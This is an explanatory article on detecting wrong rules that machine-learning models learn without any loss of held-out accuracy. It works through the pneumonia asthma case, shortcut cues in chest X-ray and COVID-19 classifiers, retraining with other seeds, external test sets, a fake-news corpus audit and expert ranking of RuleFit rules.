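# Detecting learned rules that are wrong but leave held-out accuracy unchanged

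## How an accurate model can contain a wrong rule

A machine-learning model learns regularities from example data, and its developers usually judge it by held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on test examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A model can score well on this measure while relying on a regularity that anyone who knew the subject would reject, because the test examples have the same flaw as the training examples. Auditors look for such regularities by reading the model's rules, if it has readable ones, or by examining the internals of a neural network. They also write test cases on which a sound model and a flawed one would give different answers. The best-known example comes from a medical project of the 1990s.

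### The pneumonia project

In the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. High-risk patients would go into hospital, and the rest could recover at home, which is more comfortable and far cheaper. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. The dataset included 46 findings from the start of each patient's stay, such as age, blood tests, chest X-ray results and other illnesses, including asthma. The team trained its models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

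One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the training data for if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give a typical product: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. On one of the project's datasets the program also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The published account of that rule came two decades later, from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. (Rich Caruana had worked on the project as a graduate student.)

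Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatics in the data died less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek help sooner. None of the 46 findings recorded how intensively the hospital treated a patient, so a model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

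The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted findings and turns the sum into a probability. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change its sign. The researchers also knew ways to repair the networks for asthma, such as retraining without the asthma variable. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy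 lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

Nobody in this account showed directly that a neural network had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 paper calls it certain that the networks had learned it, while Caruana's 2017 slides say "probably". The inference is still a good one, because logistic regression had the rule and so did the readable additive model that Caruana's group fitted to the 14,199 patients in 2015. The caution also meant giving up some accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network predicted best on a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some in hospital and some at home. They estimated that even small improvements in prediction would probably significantly improve the quality and efficiency of care for such a common disease.

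### When a rule counts as wrong

A learned rule is a way in which a model's output depends on some property of the input. A rule learner outputs its rules as if-then statements, while a neural network's rules are implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A learned rule is wrong if it fits the available data but either contradicts what is known about the task or fails where people intend to use the model.

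Some wrong rules produce bad predictions as soon as the model is used outside the setting where its data was collected. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, mention medical speech datasets in which the researchers recorded patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another. A model can then diagnose the illness from the sound of the room. That sound is a spurious cue, or shortcut, which is an input property that goes with the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. The cue is gone in a new clinic, so the predictions fail there.

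The asthma rule forecasts well as long as hospitals go on treating asthmatics the way they did, because asthmatics with pneumonia will then go on dying less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana therefore calls the pneumonia model correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, *Opening the "Black Box"*, he said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data and wrong for the intended use. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and he gave no count to support it. His example was a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway, whom the pneumonia model would rate as low risk.

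A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what admission would change. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets two policies side by side. Under a risk policy, officials or doctors intervene when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Under an effect policy they intervene when

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X] > t,$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the intervention, $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, $X$ what is known about the person and $t$ a threshold. If larger values of $Y$ are better, the effect policy gives the best average outcome. For asthmatics the two policies collide: their recorded risk is low because they received the intervention, and the benefit of the intervention is large.

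Even a perfect forecast can lead to a harmful decision, as *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows with a small example. A patient's outcome equals a known health score $X$, plus the effect $N$ of a treatment times the amount $A$ that the patient received, plus noise. Past patients received an average amount $\mu$, whatever their score, so the correct forecast for a patient with $X=1$ is $1+N\mu$. Suppose this forecast is 2, so that $N\mu=1$. The treatment could then be helpful ($N=1$) with an average amount of 1, or harmful ($N=-1$) with an average amount of −1, where a negative amount means less than some standard dose. If the treatment is in fact helpful, a decision maker who wrongly assumes $\mu=-1$ will conclude that it is harmful and withhold it, which lowers the patient's expected outcome by one. A decision maker who knew the true average would make the right choice from the same forecast.

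*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a similar result about calibration. In a calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a forecast risk of 20% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has not improved their treatment decisions. If doctors had changed treatment for patients whose outcomes depend on it, those outcomes would have changed and the old forecasts would no longer match them.

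The pneumonia researchers knew that they were stretching their data. Ambrosino and colleagues noted that a database of inpatients can only teach a model who is at low risk in hospital. Cooper and colleagues, in 1997, wrote out the assumption they needed: a patient who is very unlikely to die when treated in hospital is also very unlikely to die when treated at home. Asthmatics are the counterexample. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would have exposed it, but the team considered such a trial unethical, because some severely ill patients would have had to stay at home. The later dataset, with patients of both kinds, helps only in part, since doctors had still chosen who went where. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill someone looks influences both the place of treatment and the chance of death. Such a factor is a confounder: an unrecorded or ignored influence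 on both an input and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. (Intensive care for asthmatics is, strictly speaking, a mediator, a step on the path from asthma to the outcome. It misleads a reader of the model in much the same way.)

### Accuracy and the disagreement set

Why did the test patients not give the asthma rule away? Some simple algebra covers this case and most others. Take two models $f$ and $g$ for the same task, and let their disagreement set $D$ be the inputs on which they give different answers. Then

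$$\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g)=P(D)\,\big[P(f\text{ right}\mid D)-P(g\text{ right}\mid D)\big].$$

To see this, split the test cases into those inside $D$ and those outside it. Outside $D$ the models give the same answer, so they are right together or wrong together, and these cases add the same amount to both accuracies. Subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves only the cases in $D$, weighted by how common they are. (For AUC the same argument works with pairs of cases that the two models rank in opposite orders, leaving ties aside.)

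Let $f$ be a model with the right rule and $g$ a model with the wrong one. The gap in accuracy cannot exceed $P(D)$, but $D$ can be large even when the gap is zero. On every case in $D$, at least one of the two models is wrong, so two models with 90% accuracy each can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. The pneumonia models showed a somewhat similar pattern. All eight had error rates within one percentage point of each other over the range that the team examined. Yet when five of them each predicted survival for about 60% of the test patients, they were wrong about 144 different patients in total. Of those patients, 58 were each misclassified by just one model, and only 33 were misclassified by all five.

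The gap is exactly zero if the rules never disagree on the test data. In an example from Caruana's interview, a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. The rules "these patients do well" and "these patients do well if they get aspirin" then agree on every record, and more records of the same kind will never separate them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. Models with matching held-out scores performed differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviour, so the rule a developer ends up with can depend on chance.

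Detecting a wrong rule requires test data on which it and the correct rule give different predictions. An external test set comes from a different place, time or source than the training data. In a balanced test set, the spurious cue no longer predicts the label. For instance, each recording room has as many healthy speakers as ill ones. Auditors also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup of test cases where the model does worst, because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group such as asthmatics.

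The gap also vanishes when $D$ is large but the recorded labels agree with the wrong rule as often as with the right one. Suppose the right rule marks a group of asthmatics as high risk and the wrong rule marks them as low risk. If half of them died and half survived thanks to intensive care, both rules score 50% on the group. If most of them survived, the model with the right rule scores worse, and correcting the mistake lowers held-out accuracy. This is roughly what happens with the pneumonia data. Caruana points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting that asthma, a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease or an obstructed airway lowers the risk. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification, because the most accurate model for the collected data has to contain the misleading association, and changing the random seed won't avoid it.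 Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

Finally, other rules in a model can make up for the wrong one. The identity compares whole models, and two models may almost never disagree even if they contain rules that conflict on many inputs. The pneumonia rule sets worked by weighted vote. Each matching rule added its strength to the total for "low risk" or for "high risk", and the larger total decided the prediction. Suppose the low-risk rules that match a patient total 6.0 and the high-risk rules 4.5. Deleting a low-risk asthma rule of strength 0.9 reduces the first total to 5.1, so the prediction stays the same. The final rule sets held between 90 and 427 rules, so many other rules were available to make up for a deleted one. A rule about wheezing, which was also among the 46 findings, could carry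 some of the same information as the asthma rule. Switching off a rule, feature or component to see what changes is called an ablation. A neural network has no printed rule to delete, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activity as a few active features out of a large set. This gives them specific features to switch off, many of which people can interpret.

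### How many test cases a rare disagreement takes

Rarity is the most ordinary reason for an unchanged score, and a worked example gives a feeling for the numbers. Take a task with two classes, in which the models disagree on 2% of cases. With two classes exactly one model is right on each of these. Say that $f$ is right on 55% of them and $g$ on the other 45%. The gap in accuracy is

$$0.02\times(0.55-0.45)=0.002,$$

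or 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 5,000 cases will contain about 100 disagreements, split 55 to 45. The usual check for such a split divides the difference by the square root of the total,

$$z=\frac{55-45}{\sqrt{55+45}}=1,$$

and by convention a result below 1.96 could easily be chance. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Ferrer and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for the difference between two systems, which analysts can get by resampling the test cases many times. In this example a 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points, so it would leave open which model is better.

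| Test cases | Expected disagreements | Expected split | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 100 | 55 to 45 | 1.0 |
| 19,200 at random | 384 | 211 to 173 | 1.96 |
| 39,200 at random | 784 | 431 to 353 | 2.8 |
| 100 chosen from D, correct answers known | 100 | 95 to 5 (say) | 9.0 |

At about 19,200 cases, the expected gap just reaches 1.96 standard errors, so chance will put half of all such test sets below that threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the auditor needs about 39,200 cases. Real comparisons can require even more. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues calculated how many patients a future study would need to distinguish logistic regression from each of their other pneumonia models by error rate. The estimates ranged from 27,419 to 2,588,132 patients, while their own test set had 4,352.

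The test in the last row of the table requires an auditor who already suspects a particular rule. The auditor picks 100 cases on which the right rule and the wrong rule give different answers, and establishes the correct answer for each one independently of the recorded outcome. A model that follows the right rule will get nearly all of them right, and a model that follows the wrong rule will get nearly all of them wrong. Picking the cases from $D$ lets the auditor skip the 4,900 cases on which the models agree. Separating the models this clearly also requires the correct answers, because with the old labels the split would still be 55 to 45.

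### Learning a rule from three images

A network needs very few examples to learn a rule that a test set will not reveal. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used standard sets of small images, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing), which have 60,000 training images each. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to a few training images of that class. Some patterns were small marks, like a square in the top left corner, and others were faint or strong noise over the whole image. They then trained networks on the altered data five times per setting, with different random seeds.

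To test whether a network had linked the pattern to the target class, they added the pattern to test images and measured the share for which the network's probability for that class rose by more than a tenth. They called this share the spurious score. For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked training images for every reported combination of dataset and target class, and in some settings one marked image was enough. The networks learned small local patterns less readily.

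Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly reflected any of this. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the MNIST networks, including those trained with thousands of marked images. On Fashion it ranged more widely, from 85.9% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The disagreement identity explains why accuracy changed so little. The ordinary test images do not carry the pattern, so the rule causes almost no disagreement between a network that has it and one that does not. Even if a fresh sample included marked images at the training rate of three in 60,000, it would contain an average of half a marked image per 10,000, and any marked image would belong to the target class, where the rule gives the right answer.

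Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to all test images outside the target class. Accuracy on these images fell further once the training data contained somewhere between 10 and 100 marked images. The size of this drop requires careful interpretation, because the strong noise pattern already lowered accuracy in networks trained without it.

Real spurious cues may be harder to learn from a few examples than artificial noise, so the team also ran a test on NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data, put back a few photographs of a single object class in that setting, and counted how often the network assigned other objects in the setting to that class. In five of nine trials, adding just ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training images, made a significant difference. Penalising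 large weights during training, or adding random noise to the inputs, weakened the artificial rules without much loss of accuracy, but neither prevented the networks from learning them.

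## Running tests that need no guess about the wrong rule

Picking test cases from the disagreement set is efficient, but the auditor has to suspect a particular rule first. An auditor who doesn't suspect one can retrain the model and compare the copies, test the model on data from a different source, or train a model on a part of the input that should carry no information about the answer.

### Retraining with other random seeds

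For most tasks, many different models do almost equally well. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ on data from the training source. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set within a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$\{f\in\mathcal{F} : R(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R(g)+\varepsilon\}.$$

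An underspecified training procedure could return many members of this set, and an auditor cannot tell from held-out accuracy which one it returned. This can do harm when the members behave differently where people use them, as they often do.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population that is ill at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

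Nobody can list every model in the Rashomon set of a neural network with millions of weights, so the team, mostly at Google, sampled the set by retraining each model several times, usually changing only the random seed. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran every copy on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. They measured how much the results differed between copies, and checked whether the held-out scores predicted the differences and whether random errors could explain them.

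An auditor can run three kinds of stress test without knowing what rule the model has learned, but still has to decide which property to vary. A stratified test splits the ordinary test set by some property and compares the scores of the subgroups. One team compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on patients of different skin types. For one skin type, the copies' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain ($p=0.03$, which the team treats as exploratory). A shifted test uses a test set that differs from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a new type of camera. A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks how the output changes.

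One case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's held-out accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions. Even on the ordinary test photographs, where the copies had nearly the same accuracy, two of them gave different answers on 16% of the images, on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they differed on 51%.

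The other case concerned a cue that a hospital could plausibly worry about. The team trained a model on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but those who need closer watching also have it at other times, often with a shorter panel. The time and contents of a panel can therefore reveal how worried the staff are. The team trained 15 copies of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Their held-out scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes. The team then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

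The scores fell and spread out. Two copies that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps matched the original's held-out performance. So a model that did not use the time of day could be equally accurate, but nothing in ordinary training favored it.

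With a readable model, an auditor can deliberately build different members of the Rashomon set. D'Amour and colleagues did this for linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Neighbouring genetic variants carry almost the same information, so any one of them can represent its cluster. The team drew 1,000 different selections of representatives and built a model from each. The models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

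If copies differ on a stress test, the training data do not determine that behaviour. The auditor can then look for a better copy or add a constraint, possibly without losing any held-out accuracy. Deciding which copy is right takes knowledge of the task, because the spread alone does not show it. Each result applies only to the copy tested, so a developer who retrains a model before release has to test the new copy.

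Agreement between copies is weaker evidence. New seeds produce models from only a small part of the Rashomon set, and a developer who changed the learning rate or the network design might find models that behave differently. More seriously, all the copies may have the same defect, as they would if a wrong rule like the asthma rule improved accuracy on the data. A shared defect can lower the average score on a stress test, but it does not widen the spread between copies. In the ImageNet study, for example, all 50 copies did badly on photographs with very low contrast, with an average accuracy of 9.1% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

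### Testing on data from another source

An external test set can reveal a defect that all copies share if the cue behind the defect stops working there. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from other hospitals.

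| Training images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The external score was significantly lower in three of the five comparisons. Both exceptions involved Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. The Mount Sinai model's score there has a 95% interval from 0.674 to 0.838, which is compatible with either a large drop from 0.802 or no drop.

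The combined model's AUC of 0.931 needs explaining, because the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of images) than in the NIH data (1.2%). Overall, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is right when the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and it ties when both come from the same hospital. If ties count as half, the rule's AUC is the average of 91% and 80%, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

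A network can easily follow such a rule. The team trained one to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify NIH. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and one scanner's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

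To test whether the networks exploited the difference in pneumonia rates, the team drew sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital in which only those rates varied. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the internal AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC 0.732. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because hospitals also differ in their patients and labelling. Mount Sinai's images, for instance, came mostly from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling software counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as possible.

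Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even more convenient cue, the source of the image. Many developers took all their COVID-positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources revealed the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset from 408 positive images, which an online repository had gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. For a second dataset, they took both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain, though still from separate repositories. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on held-out images from it and poorly on the first.

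A drop like this can have causes other than a wrong rule, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. The gap was the same with simpler models and with stricter test labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The team then edited images to test particular cues. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

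But a model that scores well on external data may still have learned a wrong rule, because the new data may contain the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that predicts disease from sex will do better than chance in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which are used to treat collapsed lungs and so appear in many X-rays of them. A network that relies on the tube could pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition in the usual way, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. The asthma rule would likewise pass at every hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care.

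An external test set is most useful if it differs from the training data in how patients reached the hospital, or in how staff took the pictures and assigned the labels. Data from a distant hospital may not differ in any of these ways.

### Training on input that should be useless

Auditors can also look for cues in the data before the model is trained. They remove the part of the input that a correct solution needs, train a predictor on the rest, and see whether it does better than chance. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task requires both sentences, but predictors trained on only the second have done substantially better than chance on standard datasets, because the annotators' wording reveals some of the labels.

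For medical speech data, Ferrer and colleagues recommend training a model on only the silent parts of the recordings. If the silence predicts who is ill, the recording conditions must differ between the two groups. A result no better than chance is less informative, because noise reduction may clean the silent parts but leave a trace of the room in the speech. For characteristics such as age, gender and accent, which can predict an illness for good medical reasons, they suggest using a model with only these characteristics as the baseline that a system analysing the voice has to beat.

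If the input consists of separate fields, an auditor can check them one at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for encrypted network traffic, where classifiers try to tell from the raw packets which application sent them. Their program ranks each field $X$ of a packet by how much it reveals about the label $Y$:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-E[I(X;Y)]}.$$

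$I$ is the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the field, and $H$ is the uncertainty of each variable alone. The expected value $E$ is the average of $I$ over random shuffles of the labels. Subtracting it matters for fields with many values, such as time stamps, which can seem to predict the labels in a finite sample by chance. A person then reviews the top of the list and decides which fields have no sensible connection with the application.

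Wang and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. It isn't sufficient, because a legitimate field can also score highly. But it is necessary only for cues that predict the label on their own. Suppose two fields each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Each field alone scores zero, but together they determine the label. Training a predictor on all the suspicious fields at once covers this case if the predictor is flexible enough to learn the combination.

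Other tests target one cue at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that each test for one kind of difference between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets may still contain cues other than sharpness and contrast.

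### The audit of a fake news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) combines all three approaches in an audit of one popular dataset, which contains 21,417 real news articles and 23,481 fake ones. Researchers routinely report accuracy above 98% on it. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of articles labeled fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier labels fake). A perfect classifier scores 1.

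A classifier given only the subject field had an F1 of exactly 1. The real articles carried the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews" and the fake ones carried six others, so the field determined the label. The perfect score shows that the labels coincide with where the articles came from, which is a reason to look for traces of the source in the text. It does not prove that a model given only the text relies on such traces, because that model never receives the subject field.

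The data had two obvious flaws. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of a text-only logistic regression only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and the model still reached 0.926. With all the words restored but just 543 training articles, it reached 0.933. The most predictive words included "said" and weekday names for real articles, and "video" and "getty" (from picture credits) for fake ones. The remaining cue was house style, which was spread over too many words to filter out.

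Next, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. The F1 of the best linear model fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of this drop occurred because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before, and precision falls when fakes are rare. After resampling restored the old proportion, the F1 was 0.943. The AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of fakes, fell from 0.9995 to 0.987. It probably stayed very high because the real articles in the new test set also came from Reuters, which left much of the style cue in place.

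DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear model on the ordinary test set (F1 0.9993) but far worse on the new subjects (0.26, or 0.69 with the old proportion restored), where it labelled almost everything fake. Verma repeated the experiment with five seeds, and all five copies failed in the same way. Retraining alone would have given no warning, because the copies averaged an F1 of 0.9999 on held-out articles from the training subjects.

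They would also have passed a test that split the articles by date. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, the linear model's F1, adjusted for the proportion of fakes, was 0.991, the same as on the random split. Reuters and the flagged outlets had kept their house styles, so an auditor who treated the later articles as an independent test would have approved a model that detected house style.

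The last test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Three models trained on the whole news corpus had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on 1,267 of these statements, and all three were less accurate than calling every statement true. Length may explain some of this failure, since the statements average 18 words and the articles about 415. A cleaner test would need true and false articles from the same publisher, and Verma suggests that the false ones could be articles the outlet later corrected or retracted.

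## Asking experts to rank a model's rules

Retraining a model or testing it elsewhere can reveal a problem, but usually does not identify the rule at fault. If the model consists of if-then rules, experts can check them one at a time. A doctor who reads that a group of patients is at low risk can often think of a reason why, so in expert-augmented machine learning (EAML), experts give their own estimate before they see the recorded outcome. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) and tried it on intensive-care records.

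### From trees to a short list of rules

The rules come from RuleFit, a method that Friedman and Popescu described in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). RuleFit first trains a few hundred small decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 75 and then whether the blood pressure is below 80. The trees are boosted, which means that the program builds them one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. Every path from the top of a tree to a lower node is a list of conditions, and RuleFit turns it into a rule:

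$$r_k(x)=\prod_j I(x_j\in S_{jk}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for input $j$, $S_{jk}$ is the set of values that rule $k$ allows for this input, and $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 for patients who meet every condition and 0 for everyone else, so each rule defines a subgroup. A tree with $t$ end points produces $2(t-1)$ rules, so 500 trees with six end points each produce 5,000 rules in total.

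The model is a weighted sum of the rules,

$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k r_k(x),$$

and the program chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i L(y_i,F(x_i))+\lambda\sum_k|a_k|,$$

where $L$ measures the prediction error for patient $i$. The second term is the LASSO penalty. It charges $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, so a rule that improves the fit by less than this price gets a weight of exactly zero. Typically only about 10% of the rules keep a nonzero weight. On 100 simulated problems, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average than boosted trees, so a readable list of rules need not cost accuracy, at least on problems of that kind.

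The penalty is harder on rules about small groups. Friedman and Popescu measure the importance of a rule by

$$|a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the share of training cases that match it. The square root is 0.5 for a rule that matches half the patients and about 0.1 for one that matches 1% of them. For the same importance, the rarer rule needs five times the weight and incurs five times the penalty. This is deliberate, because a weight that rests on a handful of cases is unreliable. But it also means that experts will see few rules about small groups, and wrong rules about small groups are the ones that accuracy figures are least likely to reveal.

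### The gap between two rankings

In EAML, the experts see each remaining rule as a description of a group of patients. Gennatas and colleagues built a web page that showed the typical value and range of each input in the group and, underneath, the same figures for all patients. Clinicians rated how belonging to the group affects the risk of death on a five-point scale, from 1 (highly decreases it) through 3 (no effect) to 5 (highly increases it). The page did not show how many patients in the group had died.

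The analyst averages the answers for each rule and ranks the rules from the lowest perceived risk to the highest. A second ranking orders the same rules by the share of each group that actually died. The gap for rule $k$ is

$$\Delta_k=\text{data rank}_k-\text{expert rank}_k.$$

A negative gap means the group ranks higher for risk by the experts' answers than by its recorded death rate. (The 2019 preprint writes the subtraction in both orders, but its table of disputed rules uses the order given here.) Ranks put the two measures on a common scale, since a five-point answer and a death rate have different units. But where many rules have nearly the same average answer, a small change in one average can move a rule many places.

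Experts sometimes disagree among themselves, so the method divides the gap by $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of their answers to rule $k$:

$$d_k=\Delta_k/\sigma_k.$$

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children on ventilators. They ranked the groups by the chance that doctors would soon remove the breathing tube successfully, so a negative gap here means the experts' ranking was more optimistic than the ranking from the records. Four of their 46 rules show the effect of the division.

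| Group of children | Data rank | Expert rank | Gap | Spread of answers | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ventilator for 12 hours, lightly sedated | 1 | 43 | −42 | 0.65 | −65.1 |
| Ventilator set to a low breathing rate, tube not placed on the day of surgery | 17 | 32 | −15 | 0.41 | −36.7 |
| Receiving a high concentration of oxygen | 22 | 13 | 9 | 0.29 | 31.2 |
| Low ventilator pressure, hardly any leg movement | 11 | 33 | −22 | 1.06 | −20.8 |

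(The published quotients use unrounded spreads.) The oxygen rule has a gap of only nine places, but it counts as more disputed than the last rule in the table, which has a gap of 22, because the experts nearly agreed about the oxygen rule. This makes sense if agreement is a sign of knowledge, but the quotient also becomes large when everyone gives the same noncommittal answer. On the second rule, for example, the experts mostly thought that the group was no different from the other children.

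An analyst can use the gaps just to choose rules for review, or can also let them change the model. Hard EAML drops the rules with the largest gaps. Soft EAML keeps every rule but shrinks the weights of disputed ones by replacing the LASSO penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_k\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sigma_k}|a_k|.$$

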